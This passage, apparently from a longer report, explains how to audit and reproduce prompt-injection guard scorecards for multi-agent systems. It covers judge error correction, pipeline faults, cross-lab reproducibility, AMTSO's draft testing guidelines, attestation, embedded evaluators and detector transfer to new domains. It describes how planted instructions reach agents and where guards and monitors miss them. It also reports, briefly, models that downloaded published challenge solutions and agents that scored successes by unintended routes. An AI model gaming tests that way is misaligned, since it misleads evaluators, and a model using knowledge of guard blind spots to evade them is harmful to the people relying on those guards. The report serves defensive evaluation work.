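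The miss rate is less certain because 17% of 52 actions is only nine misses, which gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 30%. An outside test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* found a much higher rate. The testers gave Claude Code 128 scenarios that differed in, among other things, how risky an action was and how many objects it affected. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%) and wrongly stopped 22 of the 111 permitted ones (19.8%). BestHub notes that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different actions. A company whose agents often receive requests with unclear limits should expect a miss rate closer to 81% than to 17%.

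## Can an outsider reproduce and audit the scorecard?

The outside test of auto mode used different actions from Anthropic's, so it can't show whether Anthropic's figure is right. To check a published rate, an outsider has to stay closer to the original test. They can recompute the ratios from saved records, run the same tests again, or repeat the study with new tests.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
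|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the ratios | Full records of every run and the scoring rules | Wrong arithmetic, dropped runs, mistakes by the judge | Runs that nobody saved, faults in the set-up |
| Rerun the same tests | The system, its settings and the tests | Results that depended on luck, an older model or an unreported setting | A guard tuned to these tests |
| Repeat with new tests | The system and people who can write attacks | Tuning to the old tests, weaknesses they didn't cover | Misreporting of the original result |

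Suppose an auditor examines the invoice company's claim that its guard stopped 588 of 600 attacks. The saved records might show that 30 of the 588 runs had merely timed out. If the auditor ran the same 600 attacks again, the guard might miss 25 instead of 12. If nothing had changed, a gap that wide would occur at most about 5% of the time, so the auditor should ask whether someone updated a model or left a setting out of the report. With 600 new attacks, the guard might miss 60. The original count would still be correct, but either the new attacks are harder or the developers have fitted the guard to the old ones.

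Recomputing the rates from saved records is the easiest check, but the records often contain too little information. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They ran their own jailbreak experiments because reanalysing logged data was not enough. If the invoice company saved only one verdict per run, an auditor could recalculate the rates but could not check whether each verdict was correct.

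### Mistakes by the judge

A judge can miss successful attacks and can also count failed ones as successes. Let *a* be the true success rate, TPR the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. (This FPR belongs to the judge and has nothing to do with the guard's false-positive rate.) The success rate that a tester can expect to measure is

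$$E(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. A reader can calculate the judge's hit and false-alarm rates for each system from these figures.

| | System A | System B |
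|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's hit rate (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much more vulnerable only because the judge is readier to call its responses harmful. If the tester knows both of the judge's error rates, solving the equation for *a* removes the bias:

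$$a=\frac{E(\text{ASR})-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}, \qquad \frac{0.46-0.16}{0.76-0.16}=\frac{0.60-0.30}{0.90-0.30}=0.5.$$

The tester can estimate the judge's TPR and FPR by having people label a random sample of runs from each system. Each system needs its own sample because the correction depends on how the judge's errors differ between systems. These errors differ for several known reasons. Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, had an unusual way of responding safely that two kinds of judge often mistook for harm. Language models can also favour their own output when they act as judges. Some attacks add strings of gibberish to a request, which can make a model produce confused text that a judge counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy for each system and each attack method, which studies of jailbreaks rarely do.

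The correction works poorly when successes are rare. The invoice company measured a disclosure rate of 1%. If its judge recognises 90% of disclosures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other runs, the corrected rate is 0.56%. If the judge wrongly flags 1%, the corrected rate is zero, and above that it is negative. Showing that the judge's false-alarm rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 hand-checked runs in which the judge made no errors.

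People can remove the judge's false alarms by reading the six runs it flagged. Missed disclosures are harder to find. If people also checked 200 of the other 594 runs and found no disclosures, the remaining runs could still contain up to seven, at 95% confidence. Seven more would raise the rate from 1% to 2.2%.

Two joint exercises by government AI institutes show how much the quality of judging can vary. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents for fraud and data leakage in nine languages. Depending on the language, the larger of two judge models disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the smaller on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than people. For instance, some judges passed agents that began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification.

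In the other exercise, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested agents on routine office tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge agreed with people on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. For each task, the institutes gave the judge five to 15 yes-or-no questions, which they made as factual as possible. The judge had to decide, for example, whether an email contained an API key (a password for software), not whether it contained sensitive information. The models and tasks also differed from those in the larger exercise, so the better questions may explain only part of the higher agreement.

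Agreement on whole runs was lower, at 91.7% in Singapore's sample, because one wrong answer can change the verdict on a run. If a judge is right about 99.3% of criteria, with independent errors, it gets every criterion right in only 93% of runs that have ten criteria. In Korea's sample, the judge agreed with people on all 64 safety criteria for one model but on only 59 of 64 for another. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it could bias a comparison of the two models.

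The judge and the human annotator sometimes disagree because they interpret a criterion differently, not because either made a mistake. In one task, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues and remove sensitive data, but it read only the titles. The judge passed it because no sensitive data leaked. The human annotator marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never seen any sensitive data to remove. No correction formula can settle such a case until the testers decide what they are measuring.

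### The pipeline around the model

A score also depends on the pipeline that produces it, including the prompts, the model's settings, the program that extracts answers from the model's output, the scoring rules and the averaging method. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models in September 2026. They found 15 recurring faults, and a single pipeline choice could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

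In one benchmark, the software cut off each model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6, which reasons before it answers, reached a line break during its reasoning, so the benchmark scored an empty output. When Berriche and colleagues let the same model finish and removed its reasoning before scoring, its result rose by 85.9 points.

Changing the program that extracts answers moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the affected models was 1.3 points. Berriche and colleagues isolated this effect by scoring the same stored outputs in different ways. To measure the effect of faults earlier in the pipeline, such as in the prompt, they had to generate new outputs. An auditor who has only the stored outputs can therefore find extraction faults but can't measure the effect of earlier ones.

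Berriche and colleagues also ran all the benchmarks with one standard set of choices where possible. Nine of the ten models then moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Testers can reasonably disagree about some of these choices, such as whether to give partial credit or how to treat invalid answers, and Berriche and colleagues offer them as a diagnostic tool. Two of the benchmarks share two pairs of similar tasks, but the rankings within each pair agreed only weakly, mainly because the benchmarks differed in whether they gave partial credit and in how they treated alternative names for the same thing.

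These benchmarks mainly test what models know about security, so the size of the changes doesn't carry over to tests of guards. The same kinds of fault can occur in those tests and may be harder to notice. An empty output gets a low score in a knowledge test but a good one in a leakage test, because it contains nothing secret. If the invoice company's document reader stopped at the first line break, it would rarely pass on a planted instruction, and the system would appear almost perfectly secure. Legitimate invoices would go unpaid, but the false-positive rate might not reveal the fault because the guard would not have halted them. The auditor therefore has to check how many legitimate tasks the system completes, as well as how many the guard stops.

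### Checks that count the wrong event

The report on the *International Joint Testing Exercise* shows that passing a security test can depend on more than security. Some of its tests gave an agent a harmless task and planted a malicious instruction in a file. The agent failed if it followed the instruction or refused the task. In another group of tests, agents failed if they could not operate the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such failures. The better agent passed 46% of tests on average, but it did not necessarily do something unsafe in the other 54%.

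Passing could be misleading too. In some tests, the agent copied the planted instruction as ordinary text and did not follow it. That was weak evidence that it would resist a better instruction. Seah and colleagues conclude that testers need more realistic injections.

Automated checks can also count a success that the agent reached by the wrong route. Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, searched the centre's old test logs for such cases. In one benchmark, agents had to attack a server through a specific flaw, but the scoring program checked only whether the server showed the intended effect, such as becoming unresponsive. Several models overwhelmed the server with data instead. At least 4.8% of the logs contained a success of this kind. The benchmark measures hacking skill, but a prompt-injection test can have the same weakness. If it counts any missing file as a successful attack, it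 will include files that the agent deleted by accident rather than because of the planted instruction.

A check can also fail in the other direction. The benchmark described earlier looked for stolen data only in emails and missed data sent in a calendar invitation. In both cases, the published ratio looks normal, so an auditor has to read the records of individual runs to find the error. CAISI used a language model to search its logs and had people confirm each case it reported. This makes a large search practical, but the model can overlook cases, so the 4.8% is a lower bound.

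Answer keys can be wrong as well, so a model can lose points for a correct answer. Berriche and colleagues looked for questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated check against outside sources examined 998 of them and confirmed errors in 238. The error rate of the benchmarks as a whole can't be inferred from this, because the check covered only the most suspicious questions.

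### Random variation and model updates

Even a perfect copy of a test can give different results. In the joint exercise, two models also attempted 79 hacking tasks, with each model trying each task ten times. One model both succeeded and failed on 45 of the tasks (57%), and the other on 39 (49%). An auditor who repeated each task once would get different results on many of them, although the overall rate might hardly change. Auditors should therefore compare rates and their intervals instead of individual task results.

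Uncertainty fell with repetition for about the first five attempts, then levelled off. The leakage and fraud results in the same exercise came from a single run of 156 tasks for each model and language. Seah and colleagues point out that a difference of two percentage points in those results amounts to about three tasks.

Sometimes the system itself has changed. A provider can update a model without changing the name customers use to reach it, which would give the invoice company a different document reader even though it hadn't touched its own software. To detect such changes, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) recommends running the attacks without the guard both before and after the main test. The guidelines are a first draft, published in June by the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include makers and testers of security products.

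If 100 attacks succeed without the guard before the test and only 60 succeed without it afterwards, something other than the guard has become more resistant. The tester should not credit the guard with every attack that failed in between. Once a provider has withdrawn a model version, outsiders can't repeat the test on it exactly, and the saved records are the only evidence left.

### Do two laboratories get the same result?

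The exercise by Singapore and South Korea comes close to directly testing whether two evaluators get the same results. Each country's institute contributed six scenarios, and both ran all 12 with the same three models, ten times per scenario. They used the same criteria and the same judge model but built their test software separately. For example, Singapore simulated most outside services, while South Korea connected some tools to live ones. The table gives the share of runs that met every safety criterion, and the share that also completed the task correctly.

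| Scenarios from | Model | Fully safe, Singapore's runs | Fully safe, Korea's runs | Safe and correct, Singapore's runs | Safe and correct, Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 51.7% | 56.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 100% | 98.3% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 55.0% | 47.5% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 46.4% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 60.0% | 52.9% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
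| Korea | C | 36.5% | 38.0% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built software. That is true of Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where 35 of 60 runs were safe and correct in one laboratory and 21 of 60 in the other. But the model handled data safely in almost every run in both laboratories, so the gap comes from how often it completed the task. The laboratories' shares of fully safe runs never differ by more than eight points, a gap that chance could easily produce with 50 to 60 runs on each side. The results therefore give no clear sign that the laboratories disagree on leakage, though the samples are too small to rule out a small difference.

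Part of the remaining difference comes from which runs each country counted. Singapore excluded 17 runs that hit a length limit, all in Korea's scenarios, while Korea excluded none. If Singapore had counted those runs as failures, its last three figures for safe and correct runs would have been 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, each within two points of Korea's result.

Similar safety rates can still come from different behaviour. On the Korean scenarios, Model C was fully safe in 36.5% of Singapore's runs and 38.0% of Korea's. But the judge marked 19.1% of the safety criteria as not applicable in Korea's runs and only 2.5% in Singapore's, because the agent in Korea's runs more often failed before it reached a step where it could leak anything. Baek and colleagues publish the not-applicable share next to the safety score so that readers can tell a careful agent from an ineffective one.

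The model that served as the judge also played the user, which added another source of variation. In one run, the agent reported that it could not verify a flight booking, the simulated user invented a confirmation number and flight times, and the agent continued with this false information. The institutes reduced such errors by giving the simulated user more background, but a laboratory that skipped this step might get quite different results from the same scenarios.

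The agreement is limited evidence because both institutes used the same judge, so any consistent mistake it made would appear in both sets of results. The exercise also included no attackers or multi-agent systems, so it can't show whether block rates for the invoice system would be as reproducible. The larger international exercise is less useful here because Singapore ran all the main leakage and fraud tests itself and sent the results to the other countries for annotation.

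### What the audit record should contain

AMTSO's draft sets out what a tester of agent security products should record. An attack normally counts only if it can cause harm in the same environment with the guard off. The tester then assigns each run one of six outcomes. If, as before, only 100 of the invoice company's 600 planted instructions lead to a disclosure without the guard, and six still do with it, the 100 runs might divide as follows.

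| Outcome in AMTSO's draft | Runs |
|---|---|
| The guard prevented the harm | 88 |
| The guard detected the attack, but the harm still occurred | 2 |
| The model refused without the guard's help | 3 |
| The model noted something suspicious, but the harm still occurred | 0 |
| The attack succeeded and the guard did not detect it | 4 |
| Inconclusive | 3 |

The company's original scorecard gave a block rate of 98%, but only 88 of the 100 valid attacks count as prevented by the guard. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the block rate runs from about 80% to 94%. The attack success rate is between 6% and 9%, depending on how many of the three inconclusive attacks succeeded. A tester who counted those three as blocked without saying so would report a block rate of 91%, and one who also counted the refusals would report 94%.

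Whether a model's refusal should count depends on the claim. AMTSO is concerned with the value of a security product, so it gives the guard no credit for the model's refusals. A certificate for the whole invoice system could include them, since the supplier's data stays safe either way. The separate figure for refusals would still matter, because this protection may disappear when the company changes its model.

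The rule about valid attacks needs care when a model's responses vary between runs. If an attack succeeds one time in five without a guard, a single trial would exclude it 80% of the time. If it succeeded in that trial and entered the test, it would probably fail in the next run even if the guard did nothing. AMTSO recommends repeated runs where such variation matters, and the tester should compare success rates with and without the guard. The draft also has no separate outcome for an agent that overlooks a planted instruction, so testers have to decide whether to record this as a refusal.

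AMTSO wants false positives reported separately from attack results and, if possible, broken down by type of work. The legitimate tests should include actions that look risky but are authorised, such as a bulk export to an approved destination. A composite score that combines these tests with the attacks would fall short of AMTSO's draft, as would a single percentage from one run of an unpredictable system.

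Under the draft, testers should also prefer what they can observe, such as whether data arrived at a server they control, to what the product reports about itself. They should state the source of the attacks and the versions and settings of the model, agent software and guard. They should avoid giving too much weight to attacks supplied by any one vendor, and keep the prompts, tool calls and logs long enough for vendors to dispute the results and for others to verify them.

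The draft is less useful for larger multi-agent systems because it currently limits tests across agents to simple scenarios with two agents, fixed permissions and a controlled channel between them. An auditor testing the invoice system, which has four agents, would have to extend the method, for example by recording which agent first passed on the planted text.

### Secret tests and signed records

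Publishing an entire test is the easiest way to let outsiders check it, but developers can then train on the attacks, and criminals can see which ones worked. Agents with internet access may also look up the answers during the test. CAISI found that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, had downloaded published solutions to hacking challenges and submitted them. This happened in only 0.3% of the benchmark's logs, but GPT-5, the newer model, succeeded at it more often.

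Keeping everything secret avoids these problems but leaves buyers with a number they can't examine. CAISI uses a version of one benchmark that combines public and private tasks. The invoice company's auditor could do the same with 300 published attacks and 300 secret attacks of similar difficulty. If the guard missed six of the published attacks and 30 of the secret ones, the company would have good reason to suspect the developers had tuned the guard to the published set. The auditor could publish the secret attacks after the company fixed the weaknesses they exposed, then write new ones for the next test. AMTSO likewise asks testers to follow responsible disclosure, which normally gives a vendor time to repair a flaw before publication, or to remove dangerous details.

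An auditor can make a secret test easier to trust by publishing a hash of the attack file beforehand. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters them. When the auditor later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the attacks are the original ones. A digital signature on each record can show who produced it and that nobody has changed it since.

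Neither technique proves which software produced the results. The company might use a very strict guard during the test and a looser one afterwards. Hardware attestation addresses this problem in four steps:

1. The server's processor computes a hash of the software as it loads.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed version of the guard, including its threshold.
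4. During normal operation, the company's server produces new signed hashes, so the auditor can check that the same version is still running.

For the invoice system, attestation would cover only the software on the company's own servers. If the agents use a model on a provider's computers, the provider would have to attest to the model as well. AMTSO's draft does not mention attestation, which is understandable in a first version, because a signed record of a test does not show whether the attacks were any good or the judge was right.

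Signatures also don't reveal omitted tests. If the true miss rate is 2% and the company runs ten tests with 600 new attacks each, the best of the ten will probably have seven misses or fewer. The company could publish that test alone, with genuine signatures, and report a miss rate of about 1.2%. To rule this out, the company would have to register each test with the auditor before starting it and account for every one, including any it abandoned.

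### Access and the right to publish

Many of these checks require access that only the developer can give. An auditor has to switch off the guard, read complete logs and find out how many tests the company ran. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators more access of this kind, but they assess the companies' own models and safety practices, not guards in customers' systems.

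Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was receiving employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish all the evidence about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can see that evidence and publish their conclusions. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

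Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Without such statements, readers couldn't tell a harmless omission from an important one.

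OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules for the scope of the work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Of the four projects, Transluce's is the closest to an audit of a scorecard. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months there studying whether models try to undermine developers' methods for aligning and controlling them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team's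 access has a defined scope, but OpenAI has agreed that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Critics consider this too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but says the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

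An evaluator who sees only a finished model can't check how a company uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere it runs. The invoice company's auditor would have the same problem if the company supplied a copy of its guard but no evidence that every invoice passes through it.

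However, access alone does not make a result reproducible. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. If only six people can see the evidence, everyone else has to trust their judgement unless another team can get the same access and repeat the work.

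The invoice company could agree similar terms with its auditor on a smaller scale. The auditor could publish unfavourable results, but the company could require it to remove suppliers' data and briefly delay publishing attacks that still work. If the company could block publication altogether, it could commission several audits and release only the best, and buyers would have no way of knowing about the others.

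## Does a score carry over to another deployment or domain?

Suppose an auditor confirms every number on the invoice company's scorecard, and a hospital then buys the same system to process referral letters from family doctors. The document reader now extracts the patient's name and symptoms, and the database agent checks them against the patient's record. The payment agent becomes a booking agent, which makes an appointment and emails the doctor a confirmation. The guard and its threshold stay the same. The audit covered only invoices, so the hospital still needs to find out how the guard will handle letters.

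| What changes | Ratio it mainly moves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Block rate, attack success rate | The new model may follow planted text that the old one ignored. If the guard runs on the model too, its scores also shift. |
| System prompt | Block rate and false-positive rate | The prompt affects how suspicious an agent is of everything it reads. |
| Tools and permissions | Leakage rate | A planted instruction can reach more data, or more places to send it. |
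| Number and arrangement of agents | Attack success rate, leakage rate | Agents may split a harmful request into harmless-looking steps, and every message between them can carry private data. |
| Legitimate work | False-positive rate | The new work may contain more of what the guard treats as suspicious. |
| Attackers | Block rate | They may use methods that the test left out. |

These changes can also interact, as Litvak's study of email agents shows for prompts and models. Averaged over the models, agents let through 7% of phishing emails and blocked 57% of legitimate ones when the prompt put security first, compared with 55% and 26% when it put efficiency first. In a separate experiment on two Gemini models, a security-minded system prompt raised the share of phishing caught by 32 and 37 percentage points, while similar wording in the individual request raised it by only 1 and 11.

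The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. One prompt told the agent to compare the sender's domain with the link's, but allowed it to block an email whose domains matched if it looked suspicious for other reasons. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini blocked 8.2% of legitimate emails and Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6%. These are older models, so the figures don't describe current ones, but a developer who tests a prompt on one model and switches to another could see a similar change in the false-positive rate.

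### The same guard in a hospital

The false-positive rate can rise even if the hospital does not change the software. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 legitimate invoices contained sensitive personal data, such as a sole trader's home address and tax number. The guard wrongly stopped ten of these 50 (20%) and ten of the other 950 (1.1%), which gives the overall rate of 2%.

At the hospital, 80% of legitimate letters contain sensitive data. If the guard treats each kind of text as before, its new false-positive rate is

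$$0.8\times 20\% + 0.2\times 1.1\% \approx 16\%.$$

At 1,000 letters a day, the guard would wrongly halt about 162 instead of 20. If one letter in 10,000 is an attack, a reviewer would see roughly 1,650 false alarms for every real attack, compared with 204 at the company.

The 16% is only a forecast, and it is imprecise because the 20% behind it comes from just 50 invoices. The 95% interval for that 20% runs from about 10% to 34%, so the hospital's overall rate could be from 8% to 27%. The calculation also assumes that the guard responds to a patient's diagnosis as it does to a trader's tax number, which only a test on real letters can confirm.

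In Litvak's results, an email agent wrongly blocked 3.8% of the benchmark's legitimate emails but 72% of an extra set with links to other domains. In an office where half of all legitimate emails contain such links, the agent would block about 37% of legitimate emails.

The hospital could raise the threshold until false halts fall back to 2%, but the guard would then miss more attacks, and the 98% block rate would no longer apply. Leaks may also become more common without any change in the agents' behaviour, because nearly every run now handles data worth protecting. (In *AgentLeak*, too, the share of runs with a clean output and an internal leak was much higher in healthcare than in corporate work.)

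### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a detector on all but one of a set of datasets and testing it on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 17 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, using simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. It compared the results with ordinary cross-validation, in which the test examples are new but come from the same datasets as the training examples.

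With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. One of the datasets consists entirely of harmless emails from the energy company Enron. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The two figures come from different samples of the emails, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

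A probable reason is that most of the datasets were either all attacks or all harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a text came from. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the source of each text, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. The loss varied widely between datasets, and on one of them accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

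Shared templates can inflate a score in the same way. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a detector scored 100% when tested on a random tenth of its data. In that test, 70.1% of the prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test made up mostly of three attack types left out of training.

A threshold may also fail to transfer. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three published detectors so that each flagged 1% of harmless stand-alone prompts, then applied them unchanged to harmless emails and tables. The detectors flagged 39.7%, 14.5% and 2.7% of these. For a fourth detector, a Qwen model acting as a judge, the false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, but the miss rate rose from 31.2% on direct attacks to 80.5% on instructions hidden in documents to change the model's behaviour. The judge still ranked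 those attacks well above harmless documents, with an AUROC of 0.909, so a new threshold could have caught many of the attacks it missed.

Resetting a detector's threshold for a new domain doesn't always help. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports tests of fifteen detectors on three benchmarks: AgentDojo, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and BIPIA, which plants attacks in emails, tables and code. In the table below, the attack columns use a separate threshold for each benchmark, set for 1% false positives, while the false-alarm columns use the detectors' default thresholds.

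| Detector | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

A buyer who chose by BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which caught almost no attacks on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA. It also included most of the attacks used in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. When the attacks were placed inside τ-bench's outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Detection seems to depend on whether the whole input, including the text around the attack, resembles the training data.

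The form of harmless text also affects the false-positive rate. PIGuard gave its highest score to a tool's routine message that a password had been updated. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut the false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%. The hospital's false-positive rate could therefore change after an update to its records software, even if the letters and patients stayed the same.

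The detectors' ranking by false-positive rate carried over better than their ranking by share of attacks caught. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, it was 0.67 for false-positive rates but only 0.28 for attacks caught. A detector that raises few false alarms with one agent may therefore be a sensible candidate for another, but the hospital would still have to check, since Prismor's false-positive rate rose from 6.5% to 46.2%.

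### Agent-Sentry on other traces

Agent-Sentry, the guard that Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues built, looks mainly at where the values in an action came from, such as the user's request or an email, and compares those sources with the ones in earlier runs. It might transfer better than a detector that reads text. Sequeira and colleagues tested this by fitting the guard on their own large benchmark and running it on traces of agents doing the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks.

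The version with a learned classifier blocked 96.8% of attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6% of legitimate runs on its own benchmark. On the other traces, it blocked 90.9% of attacks and wrongly stopped 35.6% of legitimate runs. A version that uses past runs to combine hand-written checks into rules did better. The table shows its results on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn traces, depending on which runs it learned from.

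| Runs the guard learned from | Legitimate runs wrongly stopped | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The test traces themselves | 4.9% | 94.3% |
| Other traces from the same benchmarks | 12.9% | 93.2% |
| The separate, larger benchmark | 20.9% | 95.0% |

The 94.3% and 95.1% in the paper's abstract come from the top row, where the guard had already seen every run it was tested on. Sequeira and colleagues chose this set-up to compare the guard with tools whose policies also draw on full knowledge of each agent. The bottom row is the better guide for a new deployment. It has about four times as many false positives and almost the same block rate. The exact rates are uncertain because the test had only 126 legitimate traces, 11 of them for the shopping agent.

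The false positives rose partly because users phrase their requests differently in the two benchmarks. In the larger benchmark, a user typically states the account number and asks the agent to look up the amount. In the original tasks, a user may just ask the agent to pay the bill described in a file, so the account number comes from a source that an attacker could have written. A guard fitted on the larger benchmark tends to flag this as an injection. The hospital would have the same problem, since its agents take nearly all the information they need from letters that outsiders wrote.

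### What does transfer

Agent-Sentry's block rate changed little when the attacks were worded differently. It was 91.5% for the standard wording, 92.3% for a minimal "TODO" and 90.8% for a third style. Only 65 attacks used the third style, so the test could have missed a difference of several points. Still, the result makes sense because the guard's main checks depend on where a value came from rather than how the attack is phrased.

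Some detectors that read text also work on new attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract an agent's system prompt. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, and raised no false alarms. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms in a new deployment.

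Rules enforced in code are the most likely to transfer. Dongol's proof for a monitor that withdraws tools holds for any model, as long as the surrounding software meets the stated assumptions. The hospital would have to recheck those assumptions, for example whether a new connection to the records system lets an agent bypass the monitor.

However, a rule's false-positive rate can change a great deal between sets of tasks. Sequeira and colleagues also tested Progent, a tool that enforces written policies on an agent's actions. It wrongly stopped 6.3% of legitimate runs on the original tasks and 30.8% on the larger benchmark, while its block rate rose from 88.4% to 97.7%. In one set of tasks, some users wanted to email a colleague whose address was the attacker's target in other runs. A list of permitted addresses that includes hers lets those attacks through, and one that omits it stops the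 legitimate emails. The code enforces the list equally well everywhere, but how many attacks and legitimate tasks it stops depends on which addresses users and attackers want to reach.

### Detecting and limiting the loss

The hospital's simplest remedy is to recalibrate the guard on its own letters. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) shows why curated examples are a poor substitute. A jailbreak detector whose threshold was set on 200 curated harmless prompts stayed close to its 5% false-positive budget on similar prompts but exceeded it on real users' prompts, which received higher scores. When the threshold was set on real users' prompts instead, the detector caught few attacks of several kinds, despite a high AUROC for them. The hospital therefore has to repeat the attack tests after moving the threshold. It also has to be confident that its calibration letters are legitimate and that future letters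 will resemble them.

Separate results for each domain help a buyer judge the risk in advance. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) applied a single threshold to 16 public benchmarks and reported each result separately, because choosing a new threshold for every benchmark makes a detector look better than it would in use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates a more standard test from one in which the harmless prompts resemble attacks. Reporting by domain assumes that the buyer's work resembles one of the tested domains, and it requires more runs. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 5% takes 59 clean runs for one domain, but 413 for seven.

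After the system goes live, a drift alarm can warn that the work has changed. The hospital could use a betting rule like the sequential rules for halting a run:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply it by 5 whenever the guard halts a letter, and by 0.918 whenever it lets one through.
3. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the guard halts at most 2% of letters, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 and sets off the alarm is at most 5%. If the guard halts 16%, the alarm will sound after about 20 letters on average. The 5% limit assumes that the chance of a halt stays at or below 2% for each new letter, whatever happened before. Since real attacks are rare, a rise in halts will usually mean more false positives, but staff would have to read some of the letters to be sure.

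This alarm can't detect a fall in the block rate, because a missed attack looks like a letter that passed normally. The hospital could detect a fall by regularly sending harmless test attacks through the live system and counting how many the guard stops.

#### Conformal control under drift

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) proposes a method that adjusts the threshold as the work changes. The method gives each step of a run a risk score, combines these into one score for the run and accepts the run if that score is low enough. Developers choose the threshold using past runs whose outcomes they have checked. With 199 past runs and a target of 8%, the threshold may accept at most 15 failed runs, because (15 + 1)/200 is 8%. The expected share of future runs that are accepted but fail is then at most 8%, if future runs come from the same source as the past ones.

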